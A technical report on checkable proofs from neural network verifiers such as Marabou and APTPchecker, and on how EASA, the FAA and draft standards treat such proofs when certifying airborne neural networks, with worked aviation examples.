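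This way of checking a leaf also tolerates errors in the multipliers. Write *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the two units. In the case *x* ≥ 0, the equations are *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *y* = 0 and *x* − *h*₁ = 0, and both multipliers should be 1. Suppose rounding turns the second into 0.999. The weighted sum is then

0.999*x* + 0.001*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *y*,

in which *h*₁ no longer cancels. But *x* and *h*₁ are at most 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at least 1.5, so the sum is still at most −0.5. A verifier can therefore compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and often still produce a valid proof. The arithmetic that matters most is the checker's.

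Isac and colleagues tested this on the 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with four properties for each. Marabou reported "verified" for 113 of the 180 combinations. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof, and producing them made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. Checking usually took less time than solving.

The checker rejected 77 leaves. The team gave these to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that none contained a counterexample. So the "verified" answers were apparently right, and only the proofs were faulty. Although only about one leaf in 19,000 failed, 16 of the 113 proofs contained at least one failure. For the failed leaves, an applicant would have to either trust cvc5 or insert a proof from an SMT solver, as Isac and colleagues suggest. *PICID* (2025) describes a version of Marabou that tests each list of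 multipliers before writing it down and marks the bad ones for an external solver. It can also write its proofs in Alethe, a format designed for SMT solvers, so an applicant wouldn't have to depend on a checker written by Marabou's developers.

Marabou's proofs don't cover its preprocessing step, which simplifies the problem before proof production starts. The team also had to turn off several techniques for tightening ranges that could not yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

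### A checker with its own soundness proof

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++, uses floating-point arithmetic and came with no proof that it was correct. It is shorter than the verifier, but an applicant could reasonably ask why else it deserves more trust.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement checker, proved sound in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra was originally designed for financial infrastructure, and Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues had already used it to build a library for reasoning about neural networks (*CheckINN*, 2022). Because the checker was written and proved sound in the same language, the theorem applies to the program that runs. Imandra also computes with real numbers to arbitrary precision, so the checker makes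 no rounding errors.

The theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment of values satisfies the equations, ranges and ReLU constraints at the root. The proof has three main steps:

1. If the checker accepts a leaf, that case has no solution. This is the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, and the team proved only that direction.
2. Every split covers all possibilities, so any solution of the parent case is also a solution of at least one branch.
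3. By induction from the leaves up to the root, the original question has no solution.

The second step would catch a mistake like omitting a case in branch-and-bound. If Marabou skipped a case, its proof tree would lack a branch, and the checker would reject the proof.

The team ran the checker on proofs for two networks, one that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and another that steers a robot. The times are averages.

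| Network | ReLU units | Proofs checked | Marabou's solving time | Marabou's own checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 of 293 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 of 213 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The team had left out the other 50 because their files were 5 MB or larger. It also disabled the ReLU lemmas in Marabou, so the evaluation used only splits and Farkas multipliers. Without those lemmas a verifier may have to split more often, which makes the proofs longer.

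The Imandra checker is hundreds or thousands of times slower than the C++ one. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues also blame the checker's simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, and expect better data structures to help. Half a minute per property is no obstacle for a manufacturer that needs the proof once per release, but the size limit is a much more serious problem.

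An applicant who used this checker would still have to trust Imandra, the computer it runs on and the code that reads the proof file. But the applicant would get a proof that both the method and the program are sound, which is more than DO-333 requires.

### Proofs from bound-propagation verifiers

Marabou is slower than the fastest verifiers, which mostly rely on linear bound propagation instead of Simplex and so have no Farkas multipliers to record in the same way.

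In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer observe that nearly all the leading tools build a tree of decisions about which units are active. Their proof format is simpler because it records only this tree. For each leaf, it lists which units the verifier fixed as active or inactive, but not why the case is impossible.

Their checker, APTPchecker, has to find that reason itself. It reads the network, confirms that the tree is complete and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to confirm that the case at each leaf has no solution. If a leaf leaves many units undecided, Gurobi has to work through the remaining possibilities. The team adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce these proofs. APTPchecker has 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each verifier.

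APTPchecker handles much larger networks than the Marabou checkers do. The benchmark had 400 robustness properties on 16 networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters, and each tool had 1,000 seconds to verify a property, produce the proof and check it. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker finished 363 properties, and Marabou with its own checker finished 70. On the convolutional networks, the kind normally used for images, NeuralSAT with APTPchecker finished 177 and Marabou finished 1. Some of this gap exists because NeuralSAT solves these problems faster than Marabou. APTPchecker's confirmation rate is a better measure of the checker, and it was between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs received, depending on the verifier and its settings.

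To reach this scale, the checker has to trust Gurobi, which is not part of its 800 lines. Gurobi is a large program that an applicant cannot inspect, and it computes in floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues argue that checkers normally assume a few external tools are correct, and they suggest running several solvers to guard against errors. But the hidden backdoor described in the previous section fooled verifiers through numerical errors in this kind of optimiser. Duong and colleagues also tested the checker's core with CrossHair, which explores a program's possible paths, but only up to a certain depth.

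An applicant with a collision avoidance network also couldn't use the published format as it stands, because the format requires every split to be on a unit. The team excluded the ACAS Xu networks from the benchmark because they have so few inputs that verifiers can solve them without splitting on units, by cutting the input range into pieces instead. Marabou's proof trees do allow splits on the range of a single variable, so an extension should be possible.

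### Recording the bounds themselves

A bound-propagation verifier has numbers that could serve as a proof. α,β-CROWN chooses a slope *α* for the lower line of each undecided unit and a multiplier *β* for each split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the multipliers are necessary because bound propagation treats each unit separately, so it can lose the information that the split provided.

Suppose we want a lower bound on *y* in the small network for the case *x* ≥ 0. The first unit outputs *x*. If the verifier picks slope 0 for the second, it gets *y* ≥ *x*. Bound propagation alone then minimizes *x* over the whole input range, including the negative values this case excludes, and gives only *y* ≥ −1. To use the split, the verifier subtracts *βx* from the bound. The result is still valid for any *β* ≥ 0, because *βx* is then at least 0 and subtracting it cannot raise the bound. With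 *β* = 1, the bound becomes *y* ≥ *x* − *x* = 0, which is exact.

A poor choice of *β*, like a poor slope, therefore only makes the bound less precise. A verifier could write both sets of numbers at each leaf, and a checker could recompute the bound from them with careful rounding and no optimiser. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* includes a closely related test in its rules. Multipliers *λ* prove that *g*ᵀ*z* ≤ *β* if *λ* ≥ 0, *λ*ᵀ*A* = *g*ᵀ and *λ*ᵀ*b* ≤ *β*, where *β* is now the claimed bound. The paper also has a rule for merging bounds from two branches into a lemma about their parent. This approach would probably combine the speed of α,β-CROWN with a checker about as simple as Marabou's, although the proof files would be larger than Duong's.

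Such a checker would need a proof that its bounding rules are correct. *TorchLean* (2026) provides part of one in the proof assistant Lean. It represents networks inside Lean and includes interval analysis that its developers have proved sound. It also has basic versions of the forward and backward passes used in linear bound propagation. The developers are still working on the search for good slopes and multipliers and on the branch-and-bound procedure.

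TorchLean is more explicit about rounding than most tools. It has one model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic for proofs and another that Lean can execute, and it marks where the user has to trust that the computer's own arithmetic behaves the same way.

A complete verifier proved correct in a proof assistant would need no certificates, because one theorem would cover every run. But, as with a proved-correct model checker, its developers would have to redo proofs whenever they improved the search. It seems more practical to leave the search to an external tool, such as the latest competition winner, and prove the soundness of only the rules that turn the tool's slopes and multipliers into a bound.

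### What a valid certificate leaves open

The Imandra theorem concerns a list of equations, ranges and ReLU constraints, not how that list was produced. If Marabou misread a weight in the network file, the proof could be valid for a different network from the one intended for the aircraft. APTPchecker reduces this risk by reading the ONNX file itself. Someone must still show that the file describes the network on the aircraft, and not an earlier training run or a version from before the weights were converted to another format.

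The property can also be wrong. If an engineer formalises "close" too narrowly, every leaf of the proof will still pass the check. The check would also miss a mistake that swapped the units of two inputs.

Finally, the Imandra checker's exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the proof but not from the flight computer.

A certificate contains the information needed to deal with rounding. The weighted sum at each leaf of the small example was 0 ≤ −0.5. Suppose the deployed computation of *y* can be wrong by up to *e*. In the first leaf, the equation *y* − *x* = 0 becomes the inequality *y* − *x* ≤ *e*, and the sum becomes 0 ≤ *e* − 0.5, which is still a contradiction if *e* is less than 0.5. For a larger network, a checker could allow an error in every equation, multiply each error bound by the absolute value of the equation's multiplier, and confirm that the total is smaller than the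 leaf's margin. The applicant would need a justified error bound for each sum, which the formula for additions in any order could provide. None of the checkers described here performs this check.

### How large a network can be certified

The networks that a checker can handle shrink quickly as the demands on the checker increase.

| Kind of assurance | Largest networks in the experiments | What the user trusts |
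|---|---|---|
| Proved checker with exact arithmetic | 137 ReLU units | Imandra and the reading of the files |
| Marabou's own checker | 300 hidden units (ACAS Xu) | C++ code and floating-point arithmetic |
| APTPchecker | 3,920 neurons, or 1.7 million parameters | 800 lines of Python and Gurobi |
| No certificate | Millions of neurons | The whole verifier |

The last figure is how Duong and colleagues describe verifiers' progress. Marabou can also do more when it doesn't have to produce proofs. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it entered benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of photographs, though it may not have solved much of them.

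The number of splits limits the certificates more than the number of units does. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A better format is unlikely to solve this in general, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true property had a reasonably short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

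ACAS Xu, an aviation network, has only about twice as many units as the larger network that Desmartin and colleagues certified. But if each leaf stored one 8-byte number for each of about 300 weighted sums, an average proof with 13,000 leaves would take up roughly 30 MB, six times the limit in their experiment. This estimate is crude because many of the numbers may be 0, and because Isac and colleagues had switched off techniques that would have reduced the number of leaves. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues confirm that proofs tend to be extremely large, which limits their use, and look for ways to shrink them.

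A 30 MB proof is still small compared with other engineering data, and a checker with better data structures could plausibly handle it. A fully proved checker therefore seems feasible for collision-avoidance networks. It is much further from feasible for the image networks that an aircraft would need for taxiing or landing, where an applicant would currently have to trust either an optimiser or the verifier itself.

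## What regulators and standards say about proofs for machine learning

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted rules on when a proof about a neural network can earn certification credit. EASA has published more on the subject and has taken part in a study of formal methods for machine learning. The FAA works out what evidence is needed with each applicant, and the joint standard that both authorities may eventually recognise is still a draft.

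### EASA's concept papers

EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine-learning systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

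A concept paper is guidance and isn't binding by itself, but its objectives can become binding on an individual project. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA already applies the objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items. A special condition is an extra requirement for a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover. A certification review item records how EASA and an applicant settled a question, much like an FAA issue paper.

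The concept papers centre on learning assurance. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough, generalises and is robust. A proof could help much more with some learning assurance objectives than with others.

A verifier is naturally suited to showing robustness, meaning that small disturbances or noise can't change the output too much. Generalisation is harder to show, since Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on data it has not seen. A verifier might prove that no small change in brightness alters a runway detector's answer on a given picture, but the answer could still be wrong, because the property doesn't involve the runway's actual position. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention robustness guarantees among the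 theoretical analyses that can support LM-04, alongside extensive testing. These guarantees seem more likely to supplement the statistical evidence than to replace it.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, together with runtime monitors and automatically generated test data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

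EASA will initially accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and only where no machine-learning item is at level A or B. Excluding those levels makes proof tools easier to qualify. If DO-178C's qualification table applies to a network verifier, the tool needs only TQL-5 at levels C and D. TQL-5 requires no evidence from the tool's developers, many of whom are academics who couldn't easily supply it.

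### The rules EASA has proposed

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to its title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. The Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the regulation under which EASA operates.

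The proposal has no legal force yet. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. The proposed text is also generic, and a second proposal is to apply it to the individual aviation domains. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for that second proposal. Until EASA completes both steps, a manufacturer with an airborne neural network has to rely on the concept papers and whatever it agrees with EASA for its project.

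EASA's most recent public remarks on tools are in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). EASA writes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. Users who rely on an output in a safety-related activity without verifying it should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk.

This extends the familiar DO-178C principle to tools that contain AI. Most network verifiers are conventional programs that analyse AI, so the passage doesn't directly concern them. But a developer could well train a model to choose which ReLU unit a verifier should split on next, which would make the verifier an AI-based tool. If a sound checker confirmed the verifier's proofs, a bad choice by the model could waste time but couldn't cause a false answer to be accepted.

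### What the ForMuLA study found

The clearest sign of EASA's interest in proofs is *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its April 2023 joint report with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learning assurance. The project team worked on a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong answer doesn't reach the flight controls or the pilot.

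The project used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to assess data quality and the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concludes that formal methods can be applied to several key certification objectives from its concept paper. It also says the methods' scalability and applicability need further development, particularly for models with many inputs.

Some natural properties of such an estimator need more than the usual input set and output set. For example, an engineer might want to know that higher vibration, with everything else unchanged, never lengthens the estimated life. This property compares two runs of the network. To state it for an ordinary verifier, the engineer can build a larger network from two copies:

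1. The first copy receives the original measurements, *x*.
2. The second receives the same measurements with an amount *d* ≥ 0 added to the vibration.
3. The combined network outputs the first estimate minus the second.

If the verifier proves that this output is never negative, the property holds for every *x* and *d* in the chosen ranges. The combined network has twice as many units, so the proof can take much longer. Urban calls properties that relate several runs "hypersafety" properties. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies abstract interpretation to them for networks that replace a braking-distance calculation.

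ForMuLA is weaker evidence of acceptance than EASA's name on the cover suggests. The report discusses opportunities and recommends no particular method or tool, and EASA was not asked to grant credit for anything. Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Collins Aerospace (2023) lists among the project's goals proposing formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives, and positioning the company as a technical leader in the area. Still, the study gives an applicant a list of objectives for which EASA has already considered proofs, which would make a first meeting easier.

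EASA used the results in MLEAP, a larger research project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. According to EASA, the project's purpose was to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance.

### Describing the inputs the aircraft will meet

Even when the property is clear, someone has to specify the inputs for which the verifier should prove it. EASA and the FAA both call this the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* considers specifying the ODD a central difficulty, because a counterexample from outside it is of no use to an authority.

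The common practice is to take the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data and let each input vary independently within that range. Suppose two of the inputs are altitude and outside air temperature, and the data run from 15 °C at sea level to −56 °C at 11,000 metres. The resulting box also contains 15 °C at 11,000 metres. A verifier may report a violation there, although no aircraft will meet those conditions.

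Liu, who works for Collins, proposes using the convex hull of the data instead. This is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, and it excludes the impossible corner. The best verifiers can handle the hull directly because it can be written as a list of linear inequalities.

The hull makes more properties provable, but it may not be conservative in DO-333's sense. An unusually warm day missing from the data could fall outside the hull, and the proof would not apply to it. The box also excludes values beyond the recorded extremes, but it covers more unusual combinations of values within them. An applicant who used the hull would therefore have to argue that the data reach the edges of the domain, widen the hull by a justified margin, or add a monitor that rejects inputs outside the hull during flight.

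### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains how the agency intends to develop its methods, but creates no requirements for applicants. The FAA plans to keep existing methods wherever they work, begin with less critical functions and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and will start with learned AI. An offline proof makes much sense only for a frozen network, because it doesn't cover later changes to the weights.

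The FAA's technical meetings with industry have provided more detail. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to define requirements and provide evidence. A network verifier seems directly useful for two of them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What a verifier could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Little, since running the network on the data settles it |
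| Behaviour | The outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | A proof that outputs stay within limits across a whole region |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Little, unless there is a formal reference to compare with |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Little |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input does | A proven upper limit on the change |
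| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid inputs | Little, since this concerns the data |

The FAA also wants applicants to evaluate the network as deployed, and worries that the draft joint standard emphasises the development process too much. In principle this favours proofs, because a proof applies to the finished network regardless of how developers trained it. But it also makes the rounding problem harder to avoid, because a verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic doesn't evaluate what runs on the aircraft.

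The best-documented FAA case is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function to test the approval process at low risk. It gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operational domain, training data, training process and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out an agreed means of compliance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the company worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

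No account of this project mentions a formal proof, although a compact network with numerical inputs would suit a verifier well. The original algorithm also gives the correct output for every input. If engineers could state the algorithm formally, they might prove a limit on how far the network's output can differ from the algorithm's, which would be stronger than a statistical estimate. At level D, however, the tests were presumably enough, and a new kind of evidence would have complicated a project meant to explore the approval process.

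The FAA doesn't appear to have replaced this approach with general rules since then. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. A report by NASA (2024) identifies the evidence needed to assure machine-learned components in aircraft, mainly for feedforward networks trained offline, but offers only preliminary suggestions for the certification process.

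### The unfinished joint standard

A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee published a statement of concerns in 2021 and released a draft for European consultation in August 2025.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the standard's target publication date, with roughly 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to address. The date has since slipped. Slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the date, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 among the standards still under development.

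The FAA and EASA would each have to recognise the published standard, as they did DO-178C, before it had official standing. EASA's conditions for recognising it include that it cover both aircraft and air traffic management. The FAA's objection to the emphasis on process may be harder to meet, since the draft's title describes it as a "Process Standard" (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

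The first issue covers only models trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", one or more models and the data processing they need. This constituent is a level between the system requirements and the ordinary software and hardware items. DO-178C and its supplements still apply unchanged to the software items.

That arrangement leaves a gap in the guidance on proofs. The committee's 2025 presentation mentions neither formal methods nor DO-330. As a DO-178C supplement, DO-333 would presumably apply to a proof that the C code correctly implements the trained network. But most network verifiers prove that the trained network itself meets a requirement, and that claim belongs to the new layer, before DO-178C applies.

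For the small network from the earlier examples, "*y* never exceeds 1.5" is a claim about the trained model, while "this C function computes the specified weighted sums in the specified order" is a claim about the software. An applicant may need both, but DO-333's soundness requirement clearly covers only the claim about the software. For the claim about the model, an applicant could offer to meet DO-333's conditions by analogy, with a justified method, listed assumptions and a qualified tool. The authority would have to agree to this, though it would have little reason to refuse it as a starting point.

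The draft also has a counterpart to property preservation. Before the software team takes over, the developers have to ensure that the model will keep its performance when it is moved to the actual system or software architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that nobody can verify this at the level of individual items, so the team has to assess it after integration.

### Training frameworks and model converters

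A network passes through several programs before it runs on an aircraft. A training framework produces the weights, an exporter writes them to a file, and a converter may merge layers or replace floating-point numbers with numbers that use fewer bits. Another program may then generate source code, which a compiler translates. Any of these programs could introduce an error that ends up in the aircraft.

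The training framework is the largest of these programs and probably the least practical to qualify. If its output went into the airborne software unchecked, the framework would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-3 at level C. Few companies would attempt that for a framework with millions of lines of code and frequent releases. EASA's objective LM-03 requires applicants to identify the training environment, but they only have to qualify it if they claim credit for it. EASA prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on verifying the finished model.

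The same reasoning lets a project use an unqualified code generator and check the generated code. It works for training because even bug-free training software can't be trusted to produce a good network, so the developers have to evaluate the result anyway.

The argument is weaker when the same framework also evaluates the network. Suppose the framework has a bug in how it shrinks camera images. The network learns from wrongly shrunk images and then scores well on test images shrunk in the same wrong way. On the aircraft, different code shrinks the images correctly and the network performs worse. An applicant who relies on the test score is using the framework as a verification tool, which may need its own qualification at TQL-5. Repeating the tests on the target computer with its own image processing would be a good way to expose this error.

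A converter needs more attention, because its output is much closer to what runs on the aircraft. EASA's objective LM-06 requires applicants to document every transformation between the training environment and the aircraft and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. EASA studied the same problem with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine-learning avionics. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the transition. The report states that it is not binding advice and creates no expectations about future approvals.

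One way to meet the objective is to bound the difference between the two networks. Let *f* be the trained network and *g* the converted one, and suppose that

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every *x* in the input set.

If a verifier has proved that *f* never exceeds *c*, then *g* never exceeds *c* + *δ*. Suppose the converter rounds the weight −1 in the small network, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), to −0.98. For *x* between −1 and 1, the outputs of the two networks then differ by at most 0.02. The original output never exceeds 1 in this range, so the converted output never exceeds 1.02, and the property *y* ≤ 1.5 still holds. Unlike sampling, a verifier can prove a bound on the difference by analysing the two networks side by side, as with the bearing estimator.

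The applicant could instead run the verifier only on the converted network. This is simpler and avoids the extra margin, but it doesn't fully satisfy LM-06. If a bug in the converter dropped the second unit, the network would compute ReLU(*x*). The proof would still succeed, because the output never exceeds 1.5, but at *x* = −1 the converted network would output 0 where the trained network outputs 1. The new proof covers only the safety property, so someone still has to compare the converted network's performance with the original's.

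Neither approach requires a qualified converter, because the applicant verifies the converter's output each time, though the verifier itself may need qualification. EASA also expects an impact analysis whenever the computer or software that runs the network changes.

### Whether any airborne network has approval

By early October 2026 there was no clear public record of an approved safety-critical airborne system with a neural network. In October 2025 AOPA, the US pilots' association, wrote that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Several approvals seemed close at the time. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approval by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first application would likely be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection.

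EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's recent work on AI in some detail but mentions no approved airborne AI system, and neither does AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference that month. An approval could have gone unnoticed, but EASA and the manufacturer would both have had good reasons to announce the first one.

The FAA has agreed to a means of compliance for the neural network in the Collins cruise-altitude function, covering several of the agency's equipment standards. The agreement is a precedent for the evidence an authority will consider, but it does not approve a particular piece of equipment, and the function is only advisory.

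Daedalean's traffic detectors, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, are more ambitious. According to AIN (2025), the company was working on both with the FAA and EASA at level C. The detectors use cameras to find other aircraft, so their networks take whole images as input. Proofs about such networks would at best cover small disturbances of individual images. The CoDANN II report, which uses Daedalean's traffic detection as its example, relies on statistical performance guarantees, monitoring during flight and filtering the network's outputs over time.

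Formal proof has no visible part in the evidence for either project. For Daedalean the reason is probably technical, as the properties that matter most for traffic detection are difficult to state formally and today's verifiers couldn't prove them. The omission is more interesting for the Collins network, because the tools exist and Collins employs people who know how to use them. It suggests that at level D a proof adds cost without replacing much that the authority would otherwise require. A level C function with few inputs would be a better test of whether proofs are worth the effort.

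### How other industries treat proof tools

The automotive, railway and industrial control industries have their own rules for software tools, which are in some respects less strict for proof tools than aviation's.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each tool a confidence level. The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error, and on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch it. If later tests would very probably expose a verifier's mistakes, the verifier can get the lowest level, TCL1, and then needs no qualification. In aviation, the same verifier would normally need qualification at TQL-5 if the project relied on its unchecked output. At the higher confidence levels, ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer use experience with the tool as one way to qualify it.

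IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and the European rail software standards sort tools into classes T1 to T3:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss an error but can't create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, can put an error into the software.

Under IEC 61508, a network verifier would be a T2 tool and a model converter a T3 tool. The standard requires evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. For a T2 tool, it requires documentation of what the tool does and an assessment of how far the project relies on it and how it might fail. The T2 requirements are looser than those of TQL-5, which also requires tests against the tool operational requirements.

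The tool rules in these standards cover whether the program can be relied on. Unlike DO-333, they do not separately require the method to be sound. A careful assessor might well ask about soundness when considering how a verifier could fail, but an aviation applicant must justify it even if no one asks.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An aviation applicant could use its terms when writing properties. However, the standard is voluntary, and it doesn't set out how to qualify the verifier or decide what a proof may replace.

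Two further international drafts may eventually add to this. ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems, includes formal methods among its techniques, but it had gone back to the committee and was still unpublished. According to ELISA, the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

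## A certification credit claim for a neural network verifier, worked through

No authority is known to have ruled on a certification credit claim that relied on a neural network verifier, so the claim in this section is an illustration. The network and the verification results are real, but the software level, the plan and the tool requirements are invented, and an authority might reject any step.

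### The network and what Marabou found

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) summarises a study he published that year with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. They used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft (the "ownship") around another (the "intruder") and back to its route. The network has eight inputs, such as the distance and angle to the intruder, and two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each. Its one output is a turn rate of up to three degrees per second in either direction. Boeing trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulation that rewarded it for returning to its route and penalised it for letting the intruder come within 2,000 metres. The network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two general aviation aeroplanes.

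The team described six encounters in which the right manoeuvre seemed obvious, such as a head-on approach, and used Marabou to check whether the network could ever do something else. It could in five of the six. In the other, where the intruder is within 2,750 metres and flying in the same direction, the ownship always turns away.

The team also looked at the 2,000-metre minimum distance. Each turn changes the network's next inputs, so whether the aircraft ever come closer than that depends on the whole encounter, and no algorithm can settle such questions in general. The team therefore asked only whether the network can command a turn that reduces the distance when the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away.

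If both aircraft fly at speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate

*v* · (cos *α* − cos *φ*),

where *φ* is the angle between the ownship's new heading and the line to the intruder, and *α* is the angle between the intruder's heading and that same line. The distance shrinks whenever *φ* is smaller than *α*. For an intruder on the right, this happens when the ownship turns right by more than the difference between the two headings. If the intruder's heading is one degree to the right of the ownship's, for example, a right turn of two degrees brings the aircraft closer together and a right turn of half a degree doesn't.

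The ownship can turn by at most three degrees in a second, so the network's choice matters only when the headings differ by less than that. The condition is linear in this narrow range, as Marabou requires. Marabou found a violation at every intruder angle the team tried between 0 and 180 degrees. The team suspects that the training simulation rarely produced these situations, so the network had little chance to learn how to handle them.

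An applicant could object that the aircraft might never get into these situations, but would have to show that it never does. More likely, the applicant would retrain the network, and none of the proofs about the old weights would apply to the new ones. Suppose that the retrained network has the same size and that Marabou again verifies the property about a close intruder flying in the same direction.

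### Results for other aviation networks

The network's size and inputs strongly affect what an applicant can hope to prove. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed two other Boeing systems in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. They used Venus, a verifier that turns each query into an optimisation problem for Gurobi to solve.

One system decides whether an aircraft should abandon its landing at an airport without a control tower because another vehicle may be in the way. Its network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units. The system rejects the landing when the network's estimated probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, set at 75% for the analysis. The team used the verifier Venus to check whether disturbing the inputs could change the decision in 50 simulated situations that the network had correctly flagged as collisions and 50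 in which no collision occurred. None of the 50 safe decisions could change. Of the 50 collision decisions, two could change under the smallest disturbance and five under the largest. Venus answered each query in less than a second.

The other system labels objects ahead of the aircraft as a vehicle, a person or something new. Its network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. The team chose 20 images and gave Venus two hours for each.

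| Largest change to any pixel value | Verified | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the camera records 256 levels of brightness, changes of 0.0001 and 0.001 are smaller than one level. The only proofs that succeeded would therefore cover disturbances too small for the camera to record.

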